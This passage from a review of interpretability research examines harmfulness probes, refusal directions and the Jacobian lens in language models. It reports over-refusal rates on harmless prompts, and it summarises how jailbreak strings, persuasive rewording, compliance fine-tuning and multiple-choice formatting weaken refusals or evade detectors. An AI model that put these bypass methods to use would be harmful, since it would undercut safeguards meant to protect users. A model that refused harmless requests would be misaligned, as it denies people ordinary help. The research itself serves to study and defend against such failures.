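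Another approach is to write a harmless counterpart to each sensitive prompt, with the same structure. Frank did this for 32 political prompts on eight subjects, in tones from neutral to provocative. Frank paired Tiananmen with Kent State, the American university where soldiers shot student protesters in 1970, and Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. These pairs control for phrasing and, roughly, for the type of event. The prompts in each pair still differ in country and names, and perhaps in how often the events appear in the training text. Frank used the pairs to compare the models' answers, while the probe accuracies come from the other, simpler set of 48 prompts.

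Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, apply the same principle to 385 harmful requests. They report AUCs of at least 0.85 for most of the 18 languages, although the harmless version of each request also omits the harmful phrase.

| Comparison | Differences it largely removes | Differences that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and everyday instructions | None | Topic, vocabulary, phrasing, length, source |
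| The same, with phrasing exchanged between the groups | Questions against commands | Topic, vocabulary, source |
| Requests from another collection and safe XSTest or OKTest prompts | Presence of alarming words | Phrasing, length, source |
| Unsafe and safe halves of XSTest | Alarming words, phrasing, length, source | The few words that make a prompt unsafe |
| Harmful requests and harmless twins of equal length | Phrasing, length | Alarming words |
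| Tiananmen and Kent State | Phrasing, type of event | Country, names, familiarity |

No single row of the table isolates harm, but two of the designs complement each other. The harmless twins of harmful prompts usually lack the alarming words, while XSTest's safe prompts keep them. A probe that responds to harm should pass two tests that a probe responding to the word "kill" would fail. It should separate XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones, and it should catch harmful requests in plain language, such as a question about getting into a neighbour's house while she is away.

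XSTest and OKTest also include harmless prompts that models refuse, which the refusal experiments lacked. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 70B fully refused 38 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts and partly refused another 22 per cent. Llama 2 7B refused 46 per cent of OKTest's prompts. But these models date from 2023, and the rates differ greatly between models. Mistral 7B, for example, refused only 7 per cent of OKTest's prompts.

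### Do the probes work on new datasets?

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the most direct criticism of harmfulness probes. They trained linear classifiers on last-token activations from seven chat models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts were Alpaca's everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was always above 98 per cent on unseen prompts from the same collections.

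The probes then missed most of the harmful prompts in other collections. A probe for Llama 3.1 8B, trained with ForbiddenQuestions, flagged only 7.5 per cent of HarmBench prompts and 15.2 per cent of AdvBench prompts. The corresponding probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged no HarmBench prompts. No probe for any model flagged more than 43.4 per cent of either collection, and probes for the largest models did no better than those for the small ones.

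These figures are accuracies at a fixed cut-off on collections that contain only harmful prompts, so they measure the share of prompts the probe flagged, not how well it ranks them. A probe can rank prompts almost perfectly and still miss harmful ones, as Liu and colleagues' detector did on I2P. Wang and colleagues' results show that the cut-off does not transfer to the new collections. The ranking may have transferred better, but they do not report AUCs for those collections.

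Wang and colleagues also tested what the probes had learned. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 per cent on the original task, mostly above 95. This shows that surface features are enough to separate the collections, but not that the probes used them. A second experiment tested that more directly. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous content of harmful prompts with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the originals correctly labelled only 8 to 37 per cent of the rewritten prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased the innocent prompts into different sentence patterns, accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench rose to between 83 and 100 per cent.

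The probes reacted to the form of a harmful request even when the harm was gone, which is good evidence that they relied heavily on phrasing. This is less surprising given the training data, which included no harmless prompts in the style of the harmful ones. Style and harm therefore predicted the labels equally well, so training did not favour harm over style.

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their experiments support this for probes trained on one harmful and one harmless collection, where other classifiers and other layers failed in much the same way. Base models gave similar results. A probe for base Llama 3.1 8B identified 46.7 per cent of AdvBench as harmful, compared with 41.7 per cent for the chat version, so safety training had not created what the probes detected. But when the researchers asked three of the chat models directly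 whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96.5 per cent of each collection correctly, so the information was available to them even if these probes did not find it.

The probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful. That is a serious error for a harm detector, but the probes could still be reading the models accurately if the models also mistake those prompts for harmful ones. Shi and colleagues found that when Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B judged whether a sentence was safe, a word such as "kill" had about as much influence in harmless sentences as in harmful ones. Finding out whether the probes or the models were at fault would require checking whether the models refused the wrongly flagged prompts, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

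More varied training data improve the results. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 collections containing 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material a model is asked to process). With ordinary cross-validation, a linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each collection in turn and trained on all the others, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, the drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.165.

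An AUC of 0.912 is far above chance, which means that much of what the probe learned transfers, but it can still perform poorly on individual collections. On HarmBench, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was 43 per cent accurate at the last token of the user's message and 65 per cent accurate at the final prompt position. Both figures are well above the 7.5 and 29 per cent that Wang and colleagues obtained for the same model with a single harmful collection, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

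Fomin's probes could often get the label by recognising which collection a prompt came from, because six of the collections contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier could identify the collection with 89 per cent accuracy from the raw activations, and with 96.6 per cent from a version of them decomposed into sparser features. This shortcut does not explain the whole drop. The drop also appears in collections that mix both kinds of prompt, and techniques meant to stop the probes from using the collection did not eliminate it. Some of it may reflect real differences between kinds of attack.

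David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, responded to the criticism by Wang and colleagues by measuring AUC instead of accuracy at a cut-off. They used 13 collections and three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, again testing on collections that the probe had not seen. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC on HarmBench was about 0.81, which supports the suspicion that fixed cut-offs make transfer look worse than it is. The AUC rose to about 0.91 when they followed the user's message with an instruction to classify that message as malicious or benign, and read the activation at the end of the instruction.

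The wording of the category labels made little difference. The instruction raised Llama's AUC by an average of 3.8 points across nine collections with the labels "malicious" and "benign", and by 3.6 with the meaningless labels "A" and "B". An irrelevant remark about the ocean had no such effect. Gemma 4 12B showed a similar pattern. Qwen3.5 9B gained little, but its AUC was already close to the maximum.

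David and Fomin argue that the result with "A" and "B" rules out trigger words as the source of the improvement, because those labels contain no attack vocabulary. That is reasonable for the improvement, but the users' prompts still contain their original words, and the probe may depend on them as much as before. David and Fomin accordingly do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness. A simple next step would be to test it on the two halves of XSTest, which contain the same alarming words.

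## Does the signal stand for harm, for refusal or for the kind of request?

A probe that passed every control for wording could still be detecting harm, refusal or the kind of request. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful, and a chat model will probably refuse it on safety grounds, whereas it would decline a question that lacks essential details for a different reason. Separating these possibilities requires harmful prompts that a model answers or harmless ones that it refuses, along with a record of how each model responded.

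### Harm at the last word, refusal after it

Zhao and colleagues looked for harm and refusal at different places in the prompt. They recorded the internal states of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and at the end of the prompt, a few closing tokens later. At the end of the instruction, a model has processed the whole request but seems not to have finished forming a refusal, since all three models refused fewer harmful requests when they deleted the closing tokens.

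At each position and layer, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other prompts by comparing them with these two averages:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A positive score means a prompt lies closer to the refused harmful requests.

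Zhao and colleagues applied this score to harmless questions from XSTest that the models refused, and to harmful requests that the models answered. Some of the harmful requests came from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of unsafe request. At the last token of the instruction, the refused harmless questions were on average closer to the harmless group, and the answered harmful requests were closer to the harmful group. At the final prompt position, this pattern was reversed. The reversal appeared from early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. The last token of the instruction was the only one among its neighbours where the score separated both kinds of prompt by harm in all three models.

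The evidence from refused harmless questions is stronger than the evidence from answered harmful requests. The harmless group includes other XSTest questions, so a shared style should bring the refused ones closer to that group at both positions, yet at the final position they lie closer to the refused requests. For the harmful requests, the appendix suggests that the researchers chose the answered ones separately for each position. At the end of the instruction, they appear to have counted a request as answered if the model complied when the closing tokens were missing. Many of these requests would come from AdvBench, like those that define the harmful group, while those for the final position would come mostly from SORRY-Bench. Some of the switch between positions may therefore reflect different prompts.

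Each prompt gets one harm score, taken at the end of the instruction, and one refusal score, taken at the final position, both averaged over all layers. In Llama 2, the two scores rise together across refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues call this correlation relatively strong but give no coefficient. Refused harmless questions have clearly negative harm scores, while many but not all answered harmful requests have positive ones.

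How often the harm score is right about such prompts can be seen from a detector that Zhao and colleagues built on its sign:

| Model | Refused harmless prompts scored as harmless | Answered harmful prompts scored as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

In Llama 2, the harm signal is nearly always present even when the model answers a harmful request. This result can't be generalised, because in the two newer models the detector misses over 40 per cent of the harmful requests that they answer. The detector's small set of examples may explain some of the misses. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version at first caught only 21.5 per cent of sexual content, but it caught 94.1 per cent after the researchers added a few examples of sexual content to the harmful group.

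### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the models use these signals by adding a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, separately, to the activations of harmless requests. They took the harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and the refusal direction from the final position. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94 per cent of the requests, and the refusal direction up to 100 per cent. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. The two directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. But since both can cause refusals, this experiment can't show that they represent different things.

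The reply inversion task can distinguish a signal for harm from one for refusal because it reverses the usual link between harm and saying no. After the request, the researchers append the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and tell the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No". Adding a direction that represents harm should change the answer to "Certainly", while adding one that only makes the model decline should leave it at "No".

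Adding the harmfulness direction changed Qwen2's answer from "No" to "Certainly" for harmless requests, and subtracting it changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No" for harmful ones. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No" for harmless requests, and subtracting it left the answer at "Certainly" for harmful ones. The results were similar for Llama 3 and for other wordings of the question.

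The same vector makes a model decline an ordinary request and say "Certainly" when the question is about harm. A simple push towards negative words could not produce both responses, so this is good evidence that the harmfulness direction has to do with harm.

The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the appended question. They added the refusal direction to the whole prompt, because adding it to the instruction alone had almost no effect. The two interventions therefore differ in which tokens they changed as well as in direction. "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so adding the refusal direction could be overriding the model's judgement about harm instead of leaving it intact.

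Separate signals for harm and refusal would also explain some jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues appended a string of characters to harmful requests, which lowered the reading on their refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues found that such strings generally lowered the refusal score but often left the harm score high. Their detector still flagged 91 to 100 per cent of these jailbreaks. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm score too, and the detector caught only 42 to 75 per cent of the reworded prompts.

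However, the final position holds more than refusal. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer such requests, but their harm scores barely changed. Internal states at the final position still differed between harmless requests and the harmful ones the models now answered, and adding this difference to the states for harmless requests still caused refusals. A readout at this position can evidently separate two groups of prompts even when the model answers both.

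### Eleven kinds of refusal

The harm signal also varies with the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other risks, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Subtracting the direction for hate, harassment and violence made the model call all such requests harmless in the reply inversion task, but subtracting the one for political campaigning did so for only 32 per cent of them. The harm signal a probe learns may therefore depend heavily on which harms are in its training set.

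The refusal directions may have looked alike because all the requests were unsafe. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also tested requests that models might decline for other reasons. Their 11 sets of prompts included crimes, hate speech, professional advice, questions that treat the model as human, requests beyond its abilities, incomplete questions, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For each set, they computed a difference of means from 32 of its prompts and 32 harmless ones, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

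The directions differ widely. In Gemma, the directions for crime and hate speech have a cosine similarity of 0.92, but those for incomplete questions and harmless questions that sound dangerous have a similarity of −0.06. Sampling error cannot explain such differences, because directions computed from different prompts of the same kind had average similarities above 0.95. The safety categories form one cluster, and incomplete or impossible requests form another.

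The directions nevertheless have much the same effect when added to the activations. The table shows the share of harmful and harmless prompts that Gemma refused with each of four directions added at two strengths.

| Source of the direction | Similarity to the general safety direction | Harmful / harmless refused, strength 30 | Harmful / harmless refused, strength 100 | Most common reason given |
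|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | 97% / 59% | 100% / 100% | Safety |
| Crime | 0.73 | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% | Safety |
| Treating the model as human | 0.23 | 95% / 38% | 100% / 97% | Inability |
| Incomplete questions | 0.13 | 92% / 38% | 98% / 88% | Unclear request |

The results at the high strength show little, because Gemma then refuses almost everything. It is fairer to compare the directions at strengths where the model refuses the same share of harmless prompts. With the crime direction at strength 30, Gemma refused 98 per cent of harmful prompts and 66 per cent of harmless ones. The direction from questions that treat the model as human needed strength 60 to reach the same 66 per cent, and Gemma then refused all the harmful prompts. This supports the claim that the directions share a trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, and that some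 need a higher strength to produce the same effect.

The figures for weaker steering need checking. Joad and colleagues built the test set so that the unaltered model would refuse half the harmless prompts, but they report refusal rates of only 20 to 29 per cent at steering strength 10. Adding a refusal direction should not have lowered the rate of wrongful refusals.

The directions differ most in how they make the model refuse. One refusal with the direction from incomplete questions began "I can't understand what you're saying". In a test on 25 harmful prompts, all of Gemma's refusals cited its limits as an AI when the direction came from questions that treat the model as human. Llama's reasons were less consistent, and nearly half its refusals with that direction still cited safety.

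Joad and colleagues tested whether these differences come from the subjects of the prompts. They had a language model rewrite each set of prompts to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping the same subjects, then recomputed the direction. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals citing inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites meant to invite safety refusals had small effects, and two other rewrites had none. The researchers conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only one of the six rewrites produced a large change, which is modest support for that conclusion.

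### Holding harm constant

The usual refusal direction runs from harmless prompts that a model answers to harmful prompts that it refuses, so harm and refusal change together. Comparing refused harmless prompts with answered harmless ones, or refused harmful prompts with answered harmful ones, changes only the refusal, at least in principle. If a single refusal signal dominated, all three comparisons should produce similar directions.

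Joad and colleagues found that the harmless and harmful comparisons gave different directions in Gemma, with a cosine similarity of only 0.28. The direction from the harmful comparison had a similarity of 0.47 with the usual refusal direction, while the direction from the harmless comparison had a similarity of only about 0.10. The usual direction therefore seems to contain something that matters for refusing harmful requests but has little to do with wrongful refusals. It may also reflect how harmful a request is, since the harmful requests that a model answers are probably milder than those it refuses.

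This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless questions resemble refused harmful requests at the final position. However, the studies used different models, and a prompt can move closer to one group's average without moving exactly towards it. The direction computed from refused harmless prompts was also less stable than the others when Joad and colleagues recomputed it from new samples. Running both analyses on the same models and prompts could resolve the disagreement.

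### How many directions can produce one outcome

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by their effect, without averaging groups of prompts. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it would make the model answer harmful ones while leaving other answers unchanged. The method worked in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

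Removing the optimised directions damaged the models' performance less than removing differences of means. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 per cent on TruthfulQA unmodified, 52.8 without the difference of means and 56.7 without the optimised direction. The difference of means thus appears to include information that the model uses for other purposes and that researchers need not remove to stop refusals.

Wollschläger and colleagues then extended the search to whole regions of directions. For vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to each other, they define a cone as all the mixtures

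$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

except the zero vector. They found cones of several dimensions in which every direction controls refusal, and each such cone contains infinitely many directions. According to the project page at TUM, the Technical University of Munich, the effect weakened faster in small Qwen2.5 models than in large ones as the cones gained dimensions. Results from small models may therefore understate how many refusal directions larger ones have.

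A toy model with two numbers per activation shows how different directions can each cause refusal. Suppose the model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 3, and the second number determines the wording. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. Starting from the activation (2, 0), adding twice the first direction gives (4, 2) and adding twice the second gives (4, −2), so the model refuses in both cases but in different words. Any mixture of the two directions with positive weights also raises the first number, and these mixtures form a cone. A mixture with a negative weight may not raise it. For example, (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which changes only the wording.

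Removing a direction is less dependable. Removing (1, 1) from (5, 0) leaves (2.5, −2.5), and the refusal stops, but removing it from (8, 0) leaves (4, −4), and the refusal continues. Similarly, in Gemma, adding any one of Joad and colleagues' 11 directions caused refusals, but removing any one stopped at most 14 per cent of refusals across all categories.

Joad and colleagues attribute the common effect to a core of shared features, but their evidence for the core is weaker than it looks. In the main results, they report that a direction mixed from all 11 sets stopped 70 to 87 per cent of refusals, but the appendix lists those figures under other directions, one of them built from a single safety dataset. The evenly mixed directions stopped 27 to 46 per cent on average, depending on the model and the number of prompts.

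Their other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. At one layer of Gemma, they ranked features by how much more often they fired on refused prompts than on answered ones, and listed the top 1,000 for each set. All 11 lists shared 893 features. Part of this overlap could be an artefact. If fewer than 1,000 features showed any difference, features tied at zero would fill the rest of each list, and the same ones could appear every time.

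In the toy model, a single quantity decides refusal, so finding many directions that affect refusal need not mean there are many mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues do claim several mechanisms, based on a stricter test in which changing one direction must not affect how the model uses another across layers. Directions at right angles can still fail this test, because later layers can combine them. A search that selects directions for their effect on refusal may also find some that the model seldom uses on ordinary prompts.

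### Changes with depth and with the format of the question

Harm and refusal may also become readable at different depths. COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) traces both through the 24 layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A probe distinguished harmful from harmless content with 91 per cent accuracy by layer 7, but the refusal did not become stable until about layer 20. Interventions worked best at layers 12 to 17.

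The 13-layer gap depends on the thresholds for "readable" and "settled", and the early figure may depend heavily on vocabulary. Collu and colleagues' probes reached about 89 per cent after a single layer. An intervention by COAI Research gives better evidence that the harm signal and the refusal are distinct. The group identified features that fired only on harmful prompts. Removing them eliminated refusals, but adding them to harmless prompts had no effect, even at high strength. In this model, the harm features are necessary but not sufficient for refusal.

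Changing a question's format can change whether a model refuses it, even when the subject stays the same. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and made open-ended versions by removing the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions that Llama refused more than half the time in open-ended form. Llama chose the right answer to these questions about as often as it did for the others.

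The instruction to reply with only a letter, not the answer options, made Llama less likely to refuse. The researchers tested 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly as multiple choice. When the prompt contained only the question and options, the probability of the word that usually begins Llama's refusals was about 0.5. It fell to about 0.05 when they added the instruction.

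The activations' similarity to a refusal direction also changed with the question format. For the questions that Llama mostly refused, the cosine similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 when they were open-ended and about 0.04 when they were multiple choice. It was about 0.03 for harmless prompts and 0.34 for a set of plainly harmful ones. In Qwen3, the difference between formats was small and based on few refused questions.

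The drop in Llama is consistent with a direction that tracks behaviour, since the hazardous subject had not changed. But cosine similarity can fall even if the component along the direction stays the same. With the direction (1, 0), the activation (1, 3) has a similarity of 0.32 and (1, 9) has 0.11, although the component along the direction is 1 in both. An instruction about format could lower the similarity by enlarging other parts of the activation. Comparing the components themselves would show whether the one along the direction had fallen, and measuring the harm signal at the end of the question would show whether it survives the change of format.

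Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing an answer letter suppresses refusal. When they disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the first word of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads had little effect, so the ten heads do contribute to the suppression, but most of the refusal did not return in Llama, and none returned in Qwen3.

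### What to call a score on a refusal direction

The safest description of such a score is that it measures how far an activation, at a given layer and position, lies towards the activations for harmful prompts that the model refused and away from those for harmless prompts that it answered. It is reasonable to call the direction "a refusal direction" if adding or removing it changes refusals in that model, but not "the refusal direction", because other directions can have the same effect.

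To predict refusals from prompts' scores, researchers have to calibrate the scores against the same model's answers to the same kind of prompt, because a score is not a probability of refusal. The calibration set has to include harmless prompts that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers. The hazardous questions that Llama refused more than half the time, for example, scored only 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form. A cut-off of about 0.19, halfway between the harmless and harmful averages, would have counted them as questions that the model answers.

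A low score does not necessarily mean that the model treats a request as harmless, since a jailbreak can lower the score while the harm signal remains. The model may also still refuse for another reason, such as an incomplete question. Whether political censorship uses the same direction as safety refusals has to be tested separately.

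## How does the Jacobian lens turn an internal state into words?

The harm and refusal directions described so far came from prompts that researchers had sorted, so they can only measure what the sorting captured. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) needs no sorted prompts. For any activation, it ranks the whole vocabulary, placing at the top words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, either next or later. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

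### From a small change to a ranked vocabulary

The logit lens treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. The J-lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix that estimates how the remaining layers would transform it.

A small change to one number in the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the later layers and alters the final activation at that position and later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these effects. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much the $i$-th number of the final activation changes per unit of change in the $j$-th number of the earlier one. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, the table has almost 17 million entries.

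Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, over every starting position $t$ in a passage, and over every position $t'$ from there onwards:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix per layer, which researchers compute once for each model. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and then apply the model's own last two steps, the normalisation and the unembedding:

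$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ changed nothing, this would be the formula for the logit lens.

A toy model without normalisation shows how the two can disagree. Suppose the activation is (1, 2), the word "illegal" has the vector (1, 0) in the unembedding matrix, and "recipe" has (0, 1). The logit lens gives "illegal" a score of 1 and "recipe" a score of 2, so "recipe" comes first. But suppose the later layers tend to swap the two numbers:

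$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The J-lens gives "illegal" a score of 2 and "recipe" a score of 1, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The logit lens wrongly gave "illegal" 0.27 and "recipe" 0.73 because it read the numbers as if they were already in the format the model uses only at its final layer.

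The average matters because a Jacobian from a single passage mixes the activation's general tendency to make the model say a word with whatever the model was doing in that passage. Gurnee and colleagues call this tendency a disposition to say the word. Suppose the swap matrix is the average of the Jacobians from two passages. In one, raising the activation's second number by 0.1 raises the final first number by 0.15 and the final second number by 0.1. In the other, the same change raises the final first number by 0.05 and lowers the final second number by 0.1. On average, the first rises by 0.1 and the second doesn't change, which gives the matrix entries 1 and 0. The effect on "illegal" remains because it has the same sign in both passages, while the effect on "recipe" depends on the passage and cancels out.

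Averaging over later positions lets the lens pick up words the model might use further on. At the final prompt position, all later positions belong to the answer, so the list can include words that might come after the answer's first word. The passages were 128 tokens long, so the matrix contains no effects more than 127 tokens ahead.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens, which learns to match the model's final output, tends to show the answer early and skip the intermediate steps. One of their questions required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". As the layers progressed, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens gave "red" from the first useful layer onwards. On a harmful prompt, a tuned lens would probably list the opening of the refusal and little else. However, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next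 token through most of the network, so its top word should not be read as a prediction of how the answer will begin.

### The J-space and the layers where it is useful

At each layer, a word has a direction called its J-lens vector, which is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. The word's score before normalisation is the weighted sum described earlier, computed from this vector and the activation. In the toy model, the J-lens vector for "illegal" is (0, 1) and the activation is (1, 2), so the score is again 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2. J-lens vectors are comparable to difference-of-means directions, but they come from the model's own computation instead of from labels.

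A real vocabulary has many more words than the residual stream has dimensions, so some mixture of J-lens vectors can usually reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space with a limit on how many words may take part. It contains every vector that can be written as

$$x = \sum_i c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \qquad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } c_i \text{ above zero}$$

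where $v_i$ is the J-lens vector of the $i$-th word and $k$ is usually no more than 25. Geometrically it is a collection of cones, one for each choice of $k$ words. With $k$ = 1, the toy J-space consists of two half-lines, one for each word. The activation (1, 2) lies on neither. The nearest point is (0, 2), on the half-line for "illegal". This point is the activation's J-space component, and the difference, (1, 0), is the remainder that a single word leaves unexplained.

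In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, beyond what random directions would explain. Yet it strongly influenced what the model reported. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer, and the model named soccer. After they replaced the "Soccer" component with a "Rugby" one, it named rugby.

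Some effect of this kind is built into the method, because it picks out directions by their influence on later words. A stricter comparison split the model's full representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. Swapping one concept's inside part for another's put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the outside parts, scaled to the same strength, did so in only 5 per cent, even though they contained about 93 per cent of the variation.

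The lens is more useful at some depths than others. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the word lists are mostly noise. From about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through, they contain abstract words that persist across tokens, and in the last few layers they show the next token. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers lack such content or hold it in a form the lens can't read. Collu and colleagues' probes already worked well after a single layer, so an early activation can carry information even when its word list is noisy.

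### Safety concerns before the end of the user's message

In one prompt, a user reports taking either 1,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, a normal dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and says "all my pain is gone". Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens at the word "is", before the user had asked for anything. In the post-trained model, the list for the normal dose included "safely", "safe" and "maximum", and the list for the overdose included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". In the corresponding base model, both doses gave "pain", "now" and "feels".

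The two prompts are an unusually close match. They differ only in the dose, so topic, phrasing and source cannot explain why the lists differ. The position of the assessment also matters. It appears in the middle of a sentence that isn't yet a request, whereas Zhao and colleagues found their harm signal at the last token of the instruction.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested three small sets of prompts, using a fixed list of reaction words for each prompt. On nine prompts that mention a bereavement in passing, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked at the top in both models once the answer had begun. While the models were still processing the user's message, these words ranked higher in the post-trained model than in the other. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the Tylenol example.

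This looks inconsistent with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose probes flagged about as many harmful prompts in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B as in the chat version. Both findings could be true, because a base model's activations may differ between harmful and harmless prompts without making the model any more likely to say "dangerous". Post-training could add that effect on the model's words, which the J-lens would detect but a probe would not. The two studies alone don't establish this explanation, because they used different models and prompts.

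### A replication on an open-weight model

Gurnee and colleagues worked on closed Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, but released their code. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tested the method with two collaborators on the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B. He reports the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited.

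Nanda's group fitted their lens on only 25 passages of 128 tokens. Swapping J-lens vectors changed what Qwen reported, though weakly. The layers again fell into bands, but the boundaries were blurrier than in Claude, and the middle band seemed to be two or three overlapping bands. Telling the model to think about something while it copied an unrelated sentence had a moderate effect on the readouts. Tests with multilingual prompts and misspelled words also gave results similar to the original ones.

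The tests of unspoken reasoning went less well. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model presumably has to get from champagne to France, then to Paris. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country's vector changed the answer more effectively than swapping the capital's, which suggests that the model was using the country as a step. In Qwen, swapping the capital's vector always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that the vectors for France and Paris were too closely related to show whether Qwen used the country as a step. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed outright, which he thinks may be due to errors by his group or to Qwen's weaker abilities.

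Nanda nevertheless considers the core claims replicated. This is fair for the claim that the lens finds meaningful words with some influence on the output, but generous for the claim about reasoning, because the experiments on unspoken reasoning steps were among those he had found most convincing in Claude. None of his tests used harmful or censored prompts.

He expects the lens to be good at suggesting hypotheses but poor at confirming them, with many false positives. He is more encouraging about the computing requirements. His group fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four passages and eight data-centre graphics cards, although they checked the result only lightly. Applying the J-lens to models far larger than those in most refusal studies is therefore practical.

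### How much it adds to the logit lens

The logit lens needs no fitting, so the J-lens has to perform better to be worth using. Gurnee and colleagues found that it outperformed the logit lens on all six of their tests of unspoken intermediate words, though only modestly on two. Nanda infers from their variants that most of the advantage comes from including later positions.

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) compared the J-lens with the logit lens on Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They combined each of 25 facts with five ways of introducing a falsehood, such as asking how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has. Of the 125 prompts, 29 led to wrong answers that the method could assess. The J-lens ranked the true word in its top ten in at least one layer of the later band in 25 of these 29 cases, and the logit lens did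 so in 21.

The logit lens found nothing that the J-lens missed, so the comparison depends on the four cases where they disagreed. If neither lens were better, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and the probability that all four would favour the same lens is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

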